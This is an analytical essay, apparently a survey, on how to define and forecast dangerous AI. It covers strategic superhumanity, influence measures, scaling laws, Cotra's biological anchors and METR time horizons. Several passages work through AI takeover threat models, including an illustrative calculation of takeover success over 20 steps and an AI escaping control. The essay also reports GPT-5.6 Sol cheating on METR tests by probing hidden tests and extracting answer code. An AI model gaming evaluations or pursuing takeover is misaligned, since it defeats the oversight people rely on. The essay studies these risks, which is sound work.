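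*Set Sail For Fail?* gives a similar definition. It keeps the word AGI but applies it to any agent whose model of the world is vastly more accurate than a human's, at least in the areas that matter in a competition for resources. The agent must also make predictions at least about as fast as a human, since a system that takes a year to choose each move is little threat. It does not need unrelated skills such as writing poetry or making bagels. The essay compares it to an army, which can win through a mix of numbers, technology, morale, communications and supplies without being superior in all of them. To avoid relying on science fiction, the author assumes that the AI cannot invent nanotechnology, improve itself much, or manipulate people better than the best con artist, and argues that speed, memory and strategic planning would still make it dangerous.

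Both authors think that an agent's power depends on its surroundings. *Set Sail For Fail?* imagines sending a small data centre back in time to the Amazon jungle, where it could do nothing of interest. Today the same data centre could rent more computers almost anonymously and impersonate people in video calls.

The comparison with the best human groups resolves the difficulty that large companies posed for the basic risk argument. A company is a human group, so it can't be strategically superhuman, and other human groups have been able to contain companies so far.

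The author acknowledges that "strategically superhuman" is as vague as the other milestones and hopes to make it more precise. It is unclear whether the comparison should give the agent and the human groups equal resources. A commenter argues that a small agent on a laptop with very little money would hardly mean that humanity had lost. The author agrees, because the definition covers only what an agent can do in its actual situation. An agent inside a sealed simulation has no strategic power, and the one on the laptop would count only if it had the means to rival the most capable human groups.

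That answer is consistent, but it makes the milestone less useful as a warning. A program could come to qualify because somebody gave it ten billion dollars, without any change to the program itself. A developer who waited for a system to meet the definition would wait too long, since by then the system could already act on the scale of the strongest organisations in the world. An early warning would require estimating how strong the program would become with more resources.

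### When humans get better too

Another commenter pointed out that the best human groups will also use AI. A government whose analysts have excellent AI advisers is harder to outmanoeuvre, so AI systems could become ever more powerful and still never cross the line. The author replied that a moving standard is fine, because human strategic ability has always changed, for example when somebody invented crowdfunding. The author thought people could in principle stay ahead this way, but this wasn't the author's main hope because of "strategy-stealing", which means that an AI can usually copy whatever makes its opponents stronger. If a new forecasting program helps a ministry to plan, the AI can run the program too. The exceptions the author gave were brain-computer interfaces and children with enhanced abilities, which an AI could not copy for itself.

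The reply is right about software, but people have some advantages that an AI can't copy. A court can freeze a bank account, and a power company can disconnect a building. Defenders can also keep their best tools to themselves. But AI advisers raise the standard only if they are loyal to the people they advise. If a minister's adviser is a copy of the system she is trying to restrain, she may lose its help when she needs it. Judging how high the human standard is therefore requires knowing how reliable the AI systems on the human side are.

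### Measuring intelligence and measuring influence

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the best-known attempt to define machine intelligence mathematically, and it takes little account of opponents. Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that most describe someone succeeding at something in surroundings they don't fully know. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

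To turn this into a number, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and no environment pays out more than 1 in total. An agent *π* then has the universal intelligence

Υ(*π*) = sum over all environments *μ* of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

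*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment a computer could describe.

In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If a single correct guess earns a reward of 1, an agent that always guesses one head has an expected reward of 0.5, and one that always guesses two heads has 0.25. If the shortest description of the game takes 10 bits, the game has a weight of 1/1,024, so it adds about 0.0005 to the first agent's score and half as much to the second's.

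Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, even though a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments, as they do, but rejects the preference for simple explanations as a basis for the definition. The measure is also hard to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a computer can only approach the true value over time.

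A more specific problem with using universal intelligence to measure danger is that it gives very little weight to environments that take a long program to describe. An environment can contain other agents, but a realistic one with a parliament, a press and an army would need a very long program. Even if 1,000 bits were enough, that environment could change an agent's score by at most about 10^-301. Two agents could therefore have practically the same universal intelligence even if one is hopeless at politics and the other could run a country.

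*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that the usual concept of AGI neglects how other agents affect what an AI can do and which strategies it adopts. To address this gap, its formal model defines a measure called "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a "resemblance class" of environments with several agents in them. Such a class includes only environments that resemble each other, such as different city governments, rather than every environment a computer could describe.

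A small example, with a simpler definition of influence than a full formal model would use, shows how the two kinds of measure can give different results. Agents A and B each solve a maze and a puzzle alone. The maze takes 3 bits to describe and the puzzle takes 5. Each agent then advises a planning officer who must choose between building a road and a park. The researcher tells the agent to aim for the road in half of the trials and the park in the other half.

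| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in the maze | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward in the puzzle | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Contribution of both to universal intelligence | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Officer builds the road when the agent wants the road | 55% | 90% |
| Officer builds the road when the agent wants the park | 45% | 20% |
| Influence (the difference) | 10 points | 70 points |

Both agents score 0.8/8 + 0.6/32 = 0.119 on the solitary tasks, but B has seven times as much influence over the officer. It is important to vary what the agent wants, because an agent that wanted a road and got one may just have been lucky in its officer, whereas B mostly gets its way whichever result it wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) similarly treats human power as people's ability to bring about whatever they might happen to desire.

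Measuring B's influence over one officer isn't enough, since B may have found a weakness peculiar to her. Suppose B's influence is 50 points over a second officer, and only 15 over a third who has an AI adviser to check B's claims. B's average over the three is 45 points. If every officer had such an adviser, the average might fall to 15 even though B hadn't changed. Power-intelligence therefore depends partly on the people and AIs around an agent, so a developer can't measure it once in a laboratory and expect the result to hold everywhere.

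*Defining dangerous AI* calls an agent dangerous only if it has influence over others and its relationship with them might give it a reason to harm them. The paper examines competition, dependence and complementarity. B has little reason to harm the officer if it needs her signature and she needs its traffic forecasts, but it may have one if both want the same budget. This condition improves on a list of skills because it includes motive, but relationships change. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* predicts that humans will be more like pawns than players once uncontrolled strategic agents exist, and that they will lose the resources they need to survive when machines can replace their physical work. An agent that depends on people today is safer for that reason, but it becomes less safe as robots improve and reduce that dependence.

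These definitions also assume that some agent gains the power that people lose. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes how people could lose their influence without any machine seizing it, because machines become more competitive than people in almost every role in society, including decision-making. If a thousand planning officers each followed the advice of a different AI, none of the AI systems would have much power, but the officers would no longer decide anything. Measuring how much influence people have, rather than how much each AI has, could detect this. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* tracks which coalitions can decide an outcome, and identifies an end state in which one minimal coalition decides everything. RAND recommends testing whether an AI system reduces the number of humans in such coalitions, because existing evaluations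 don't.

### Red lines

The writer Karl von Wendt wanted a definition that could go into a law. In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, from August 2022, he asks what a global ban on "dangerous AI" should prohibit. He hoped that a shared understanding of the necessary and sufficient conditions might even work without a law, because no investor profits from the end of the world. (A commenter asked how long it would take for some idiot to build the thing anyway.)

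Von Wendt also avoids human-level ability as the standard. He thinks that an AI with superhuman strategy and persuasion could manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise an image. He lists seven features that might make a system more dangerous:

- *broadness*, the number of areas in which it is capable;
- *complexity*, for example the number of parameters in a neural network;
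- *opaqueness*, or how hard it is to understand;
- a *world model* that covers a lot and is precise;
- *strategic awareness*, in Carlsmith's sense;
- lack of *stability*, as when a system keeps learning or improves itself;
- *computing power*, including how fast it reacts.

Only some of these features have much to do with gaining power. Complexity, opaqueness and instability make a system hard to predict, which is a reason for caution, but a weather system is also complex and unstable, and it doesn't try to control anyone. The features a regulator could measure most easily, such as the number of parameters, tend to be the least connected to a takeover. Von Wendt says he doesn't know how relevant the features are, how they interact, or whether any has a threshold that could serve as a red line. His list is a set of things to investigate, though AI laboratories have since written thresholds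 of their own.

Von Wendt deliberately left out connections to the outside world, such as internet access and robots. He argued that an AI that would be dangerous with internet access is dangerous without it, because somebody may connect it later, just as dynamite is dangerous even when nobody is holding a match to it. A commenter replied that dynamite has all its explosive power when it leaves the factory, whereas a learning system develops its most dangerous abilities through contact with the world during training. Both points can be true, because the commenter's is a reason to restrict how people train AI systems, while von Wendt's concerns what they should do with a finished one.

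Von Wendt's view conflicts with the 2025 definition, under which an agent without resources has no strategic power. His view is better for deciding whether a company may build or publish a system, while the 2025 definition is better for deciding how much money and access a system may have once it exists.

### Ball's case that intelligence doesn't buy power

In *2023*, a 2026 essay about opinions he formed three years earlier, Dean Ball agrees that power is what matters but denies that a superintelligence would get enough of it. Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy, expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. He also expects malicious use of AI to cause harm, some of it perhaps catastrophic. But he thinks a misaligned AI that tried to take over the world would fail even if nobody had built any safeguards against it.

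Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and separates it from knowledge. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball, but Ball would do better in a biology exam. If Aristotle had brought up a child with an IQ of 1,000, Ball doubts that the child would have invented all of modern science, because most of it doesn't follow from first principles.

Ball argues that there are some things nobody can work out in advance. He imagines a dry, mountainous planet that is about to get rain, and a superintelligence that must use a map to predict exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no calculation could give the answer sooner than waiting for the rivers and lakes to form, a property Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Economies, cells and ecosystems are also complex systems, so people learn about them mostly by trying things,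 which takes time and money however clever they are. Other knowledge is secret, or spread across an organisation so that no single person has it. Ball's example is the chip manufacturer TSMC.

A takeover would need capital, successful dealings with unpredictable systems, hidden knowledge, and a way past many procedures that involve human oversight. Ball is highly confident that these requirements together would stop a superintelligence, though he doesn't claim that any one of them would.

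Ball's critics reply that an AI only has to outdo humans, who can't predict the rivers either, and doesn't have to be omniscient or omnipotent. Species have driven others extinct without being vastly more intelligent, and one critic added that Ball's argument would equally prove that humans could never cause human extinction. Critics also found it odd to call capital an obstacle, because companies build AI systems to make money. And people may remove the obstacles themselves. If they eventually let AI systems run laboratories, armies and infrastructure, a takeover could start from a position of great strength. On oversight, *Extreme power concentration* argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse an order, but that a ruler with enough AI agents might need far fewer.

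The reply defeats any argument that takeover is impossible because intelligence has limits, but a weaker form of Ball's argument can survive. Like the chess engine without most of its pieces, an AI that starts with far fewer resources than humanity could lose to less skilled opponents, especially if neither side can predict what will happen. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire in the sixteenth century supports both sides. A few hundred Spaniards won in a country they barely understood, so a small force can win without foreseeing everything. But they also had many local allies and unknowingly brought diseases that helped them.

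EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler must also be safe from future attacks. The obstacles Ball describes are more convincing for an AI that wants to rule than for one that only needs to release a pathogen and doesn't care what happens to its computers afterwards.

The chance of a successful takeover depends heavily on how many steps it requires, how likely each step is to succeed, and whether failed steps can be retried. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover requires 20 steps, and that bad luck limits even a perfect planner to a 95% chance of success at each. If one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the planner can retry each failed step once, its chance at each step rises to 99.75%, and its overall chance rises to about 95%. If the limit is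 75% and there are no retries, the overall chance is about 0.3%. Ball evidently imagines many steps, low limits and few retries, whereas his critics imagine an AI that either fails quietly and tries again or already controls so much that only a few steps remain.

Ball and his critics disagree about how much an advantage in skill increases an agent's control over people and resources when it starts with little and its opponents can respond. Researchers could test this on a small scale. They could put AI agents of different ability into a simulated economy with teams of people who have good tools, and vary how much money the agents start with and how predictable the economy is. Both sides could bargain, form alliances and expel anyone they distrust. If Ball is right, the agents' final share of the resources should depend mostly on what they started with, and extra skill should help less as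 the economy becomes harder to predict. His critics should expect the most capable agents to end up with a large share even from a poor start. However, the people in such an experiment would know they were in a contest, whereas a real AI might try to hide this from its opponents.

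## What forecasts from compute and task length measure

Ball, like most of his critics, expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves. Forecasts of when this will happen usually start from compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Getting from compute to danger takes three inferences. The first is that more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The second is that a lower loss makes the model more skilful, and the third is that a system with enough skill will be the kind of agent people fear. Engineers have tested the first inference thoroughly, but their data give almost no support to the step from skill to a dangerous agent.

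### From compute to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where log is the natural logarithm and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0 would require predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do because the writer could always have chosen another word.

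Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They found that developers should double the text whenever they double the parameters, and that most large models of the time had been trained on far too little text for their size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

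They also fitted a formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms are what the model loses by being finite and by having finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published values did not fit the data. Those values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, and the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded its figures. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again:

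*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

This version is consistent with a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined discrepancies of up to 15% in the models' parameter counts and found that the ratio still held.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed 6 × *N* × *D* = 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) gives the same figure. A developer with a hundred times as much compute would use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

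| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss that no scaling removes | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Total loss | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

The total loss falls by only 0.088, or about 4%, but the part that scaling can remove falls by more than half. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%.

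The calculation doesn't include planning or goals, and acquiring them would barely change the loss. Suppose predicting one token in a million depends on working out a long plan, and a model goes from giving the right token a 1% chance in those cases to being certain of it. That would be a large change in what the model can do, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.0000046, about 19,000 times less than the hundredfold rise in compute does. The formula also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that, according to Bengio, typically gives it goals.

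Nonetheless, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, where *L* is the loss, so in the example it falls from 7.2 to 6.6. Perplexity could show how quickly a laboratory's models are getting better at prediction, but a regulator would learn very little from it about what those models do.

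### From loss to skill

Chinchilla fits the usual pattern, in which a model that predicts better also does better on tests. But the same improvement in prediction doesn't always raise test scores by the same amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists two exceptions to the pattern: emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task.

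Researchers also have no agreed unit of skill for the loss to predict. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement in an AI system, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If so, the shape of a capability curve depends partly on the choice of scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. As Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, the order reversed, with 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. Epoch AI has also found that recent progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train a model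 by rewarding correct ones. A computer can't check skills like persuading a minister or holding a coalition together in this way, so a forecaster who extends the index to them is guessing.

Compute no longer accounts for all of the change in pace, either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that they were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed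 most of the evidence that METR found most useful before publication. But if METR is right, someone who watched only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential forecast from compute. She tried to predict when people would build transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then the year in which somebody could afford it. Nobody knew how much compute it would take, so she based several estimates, called anchors, on biology.

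- The *lifetime* anchor is the computation that a human brain does while growing up. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in 32 years, or ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.
- The *neural network* anchors imagine an artificial network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and then estimate how much training it would need. This depends on how long the system has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years. A year has 32 million seconds, so the same number of lessons costs about 32 million times as much if each takes a year rather than a second.
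- The *genome* anchor gives the network about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The *evolution* anchor is the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in tiny worms. The figure usually quoted from Cotra's report is about 10^41 FLOP, although Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective, gives 10^45.

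Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The retrospective puts the system she had in mind about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, which implies a typical requirement near 10^35. *Biological Anchors*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that she derived from this a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

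Most of the forecast's error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less compute. Cotra expected it to add about 30% a year, but it added about 200%. She based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition and said she had done very little research into the question. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Starting from 2020, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. This calculation is cruder than Cotra's model, which used a range of requirements and let growth vary, but it shows how much depended on the rate. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

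Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method in 2021. He argued that the compute a brain uses doesn't determine how much a different method needs. Nobody in 1900 could have worked out from the calories a pigeon burns how much fuel an aeroplane needs, or when somebody would build one. He thought people could reasonably predict that AGI would arrive eventually, since brains show that the problem has a solution, but could almost never predict when an invention like this would arrive until about two years beforehand. Physicists, for example, foresaw nuclear weapons but not that they would arrive in 1945. He also pointed out that earlier forecasters had anchored on the computing power of a single brain, while Cotra's proposal required ten trillion times as much. Biology doesn't constrain the forecast very much if it permits estimates that far apart.

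Karnofsky replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but thought the method could still limit the plausible dates. It would be surprising if developers could afford as much computation as evolution used and still couldn't build a transformative system. Yudkowsky accepted that such an estimate might be a soft upper limit on the date. But an upper limit is a poor reason to make 2052 the median, because researchers will meanwhile look for methods that need less computation.

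How the argument looks now depends on what counts as a new method. The retrospective finds that the change of paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened, since progress still comes largely from more compute and steady improvements to the same kind of model. It credits him with expecting AGI before the 2050s, though as of 2026 that too is a forecast. He seems to deserve further credit because Cotra's forecast went wrong on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how fast the compute that a method needs falls, and that rate couldn't be derived from biology.

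For specifying danger, the accuracy of Cotra's date matters less than what it refers to, which is the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, and a very accurate predictor with no goals, consulted by thousands of scientists, might transform the world as thoroughly as an agent would. Cotra's forecast can therefore inform Carlsmith's first premise, about when it becomes possible to build powerful systems, but it is not evidence about whether they will seek power. The only part of the forecast that resembles a dangerous property is the horizon, the length of time a system must act before it learns how well it did.

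### METR's time horizon

METR measures a related quantity by watching what models do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

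*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour ones.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them separately. The 50% success rate is an average over uneven results. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to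 the project, who would need longer than an experienced colleague.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. That is at least four doublings in little more than a year, faster than the doubling every seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for the period since 2019. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. For example, going from the 110-minute horizon, approximately, of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 to a working month of about 167 hours takes six and a half doublings. That would take just under four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and a little over two if it doubles every four.

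METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind these figures, because only five of the 228 tasks were that long (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails. Estimates below 16 hours can be imprecise too. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR's David Rein stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

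METR (2026) considered none of its time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol reliable because the model cheated on some tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimates ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

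In November 2026 METR published new measurements, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

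*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, found that human time tracked how difficult tasks were for AI fairly well overall, despite an irregularity between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that completes day-long software jobs can also plainly do something its predecessors couldn't. Nathan Witkin therefore goes too far in *Against the METR graph* when he argues that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the human sample so small and biased, that it is hard to say what of substance one learns from the chart. It is more reasonable to question how far the result carries over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but at very different levels.

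Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks were messier, and models could handle only far shorter ones. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This isn't a clean test either, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as models improve. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of anybody's job.

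### Which dangerous properties a long task tests

Kwa and colleagues attribute the rise in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and the use of tools. METR's typical long task is to debug a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A model can't do this without some of the planning, coherence and flexibility on Ngo's list, and Soares would call its persistence a kind of wanting. The time horizon is therefore much better evidence about agency than the loss is. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, it also provides a scale that can settle a bet between two people.

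An AI attempting a takeover, however, would face opponents, such as a security team, who change their behaviour in response to what it does. Witkin quotes METR's list of the ways in which the tasks in its 2025 paper differed from real ones. None of the tasks involved cooperating or competing with another agent, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalised mistakes. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model could keep a plan going while competent people worked to stop it, which is the ability that Bostrom's strategising and the "strategically superhuman" milestone were meant to capture.

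A programmer whose code fails half the time can run it again, but a system whose first attempt to escape control fails may not get another, so it would need a success rate closer to 99%. On the simplified curve above, with *k* equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. The real figure could be quite different, and METR doesn't report one because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, a forecaster who treats a 50% horizon as the length of plot a model could carry out against resistance is probably overestimating that length by a wide margin.

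The tasks barely test strategic awareness, since a model could finish all of them without ever representing what power over people would bring it. Affordances are fixed in advance, and the model generally gets the same tools and instructions as the human professionals. Somebody else always supplies the goal, so a long horizon, like a high score on Everitt's block-building tasks, can't show whether the model has goals of its own. METR acknowledges in its September 2026 summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 that it did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

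GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was an exception, because a capability test accidentally revealed a propensity. The model pursued a high score by means its instructions ruled out. Anyone measuring the model's time horizon needs to remove the effect of the cheating, but it may be the evaluation's most informative result about whether the model is dangerous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, since this suggests that people would also notice worse behavior. It added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to hide them.

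These curves are still useful in arguments about risk. A system that loses track of its task after five minutes can't run a long campaign against humanity by itself, so short horizons were once a good reason for calm about takeover, though never about misuse. That reason disappears as horizons lengthen, and whether there are other reasons for calm depends on properties the curves don't track. Some critics also argue that current models differ in kind from the systems people fear, in which case longer horizons alone would not turn them into such systems.

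The choice of goals may be the hardest of these properties to test with a set task. METR came closest when it asked models for new evaluations, because they had to decide what was worth measuring. They did badly, but even a model that did well would be choosing a project because somebody had asked for one. To learn whether a model takes up projects that nobody asked for, researchers would have to give it time and tools but no instructions, and they would have no human completion time to compare it with.

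## The case that language models lack the dangerous qualities

Several writers think language models lack something that a dangerous agent needs, and that making the models larger won't add it. Roughly, they expect that a language model might one day finish month-long software jobs and still have no projects of its own. They also expect AGI to be very dangerous once somebody builds it by another method.

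### Constantin's missing qualities

Sarah Constantin accepted more of the risk argument than one might guess from the title of her essay, *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* (2023). She agreed that alignment, the problem of giving an AI system safe goals, is very hard. But she expected AGI that acts as an agent to be more than ten years away, because she doubted that language models or the other main lines of research would produce three qualities it needs:

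- *World models*: the system represents things in the world separately from the format in which it learns about them. Constantin pointed out that a chess engine that has learned from one way of writing down positions generally can't apply its skill to another.
- *Causal reasoning*: it can work out what its own actions would bring about. Someone who has only watched trees sway on windy days might guess that the swaying causes the wind. Shaking a tree would correct the mistake.
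- *Goals that survive a change in its concepts*: it goes on pursuing the same thing after it learns that its picture of the world was wrong. Suppose an agent has to keep Maria Lopez's medical file up to date, and discovers that the clinic has put two patients of that name in one file. A nurse would see at once that the job had always been about a person. An agent whose goal was tied to the file might not know what to do next.

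None of these qualities comes with a scale, so it is hard to say when a system has enough of one to be dangerous. Readers also disputed the chess example, since anyone can connect a chess engine to a program that reads the board from a photograph. The engine still can't read the photograph by itself, but the danger depends on the whole system people run, as it does with Bengio's predictor.

One reader suggested that AI systems could practise causal reasoning by acting in video games, which would take few resources. Coding agents now get similar practice all the time. An agent changes a line of code, runs the program and sees whether the fault has gone, which is the same kind of experiment as shaking the tree. There is also some evidence of world models. Arghal and colleagues found a rough map of the grid inside the small model they studied, though a grid is a very simple world.

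Whether a language model's goals would survive new concepts is harder to judge. A reply to *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* argues that human concepts pose no difficulty for language models, which have read over a trillion tokens of text that uses them. A model would therefore probably understand the mix-up at the clinic. This is weaker evidence about how it would handle discoveries that no human has made, and an agent can understand a concept without continuing to act on it. Researchers could put an agent in a simulated world, give it a goal in terms that turn out to be mistaken, and ask several people beforehand what the goal should mean once the mistake is discovered. If the agent usually interpreted the goal as they did and kept pursuing it, it would have this quality to a useful degree.

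### Byrnes's model-based agent

In *My AGI Threat Model*, which he posted in March 2021, Steven Byrnes described a system whose makers would build in a world model and a planner from the start. He thinks the human brain works in roughly this way, so he is confident that the design can produce general intelligence, and less confident about any other. It is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and plans with a model of its surroundings. It has four parts:

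- The *world model* predicts what will happen.
- The *value function* scores whatever the world model can represent, from a game of football to the idea of differentiating both sides of an equation.
- The *planner* looks for actions whose predicted results score well.
- The *reward calculator* sends a signal when something good or bad happens, and the signal adjusts the value function. People write this part themselves.

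The other three parts learn, and keep learning while the system is in use. Byrnes thought this was unavoidable, because an agent that wants to invent a better microscope and realises it needs a smaller laser has to start valuing smaller lasers.

There is little room to argue about whether such a system has goals, since it compares possible futures and picks the one it scores highest. The difficulty is that people choose the rewards while the agent plans with its values. Byrnes assumed that the values would change by some version of temporal-difference learning, which in its simplest form is

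change in *V*(now) = *α* × [reward + *V*(next) − *V*(now)].

*V* is the value of a situation and *α* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If all goes well, *V* comes to predict the total future reward. As a commenter on Byrnes's post explained, an agent that earns rewards for being high up should put a low value on standing at the top of a slide, because it will soon be at the bottom.

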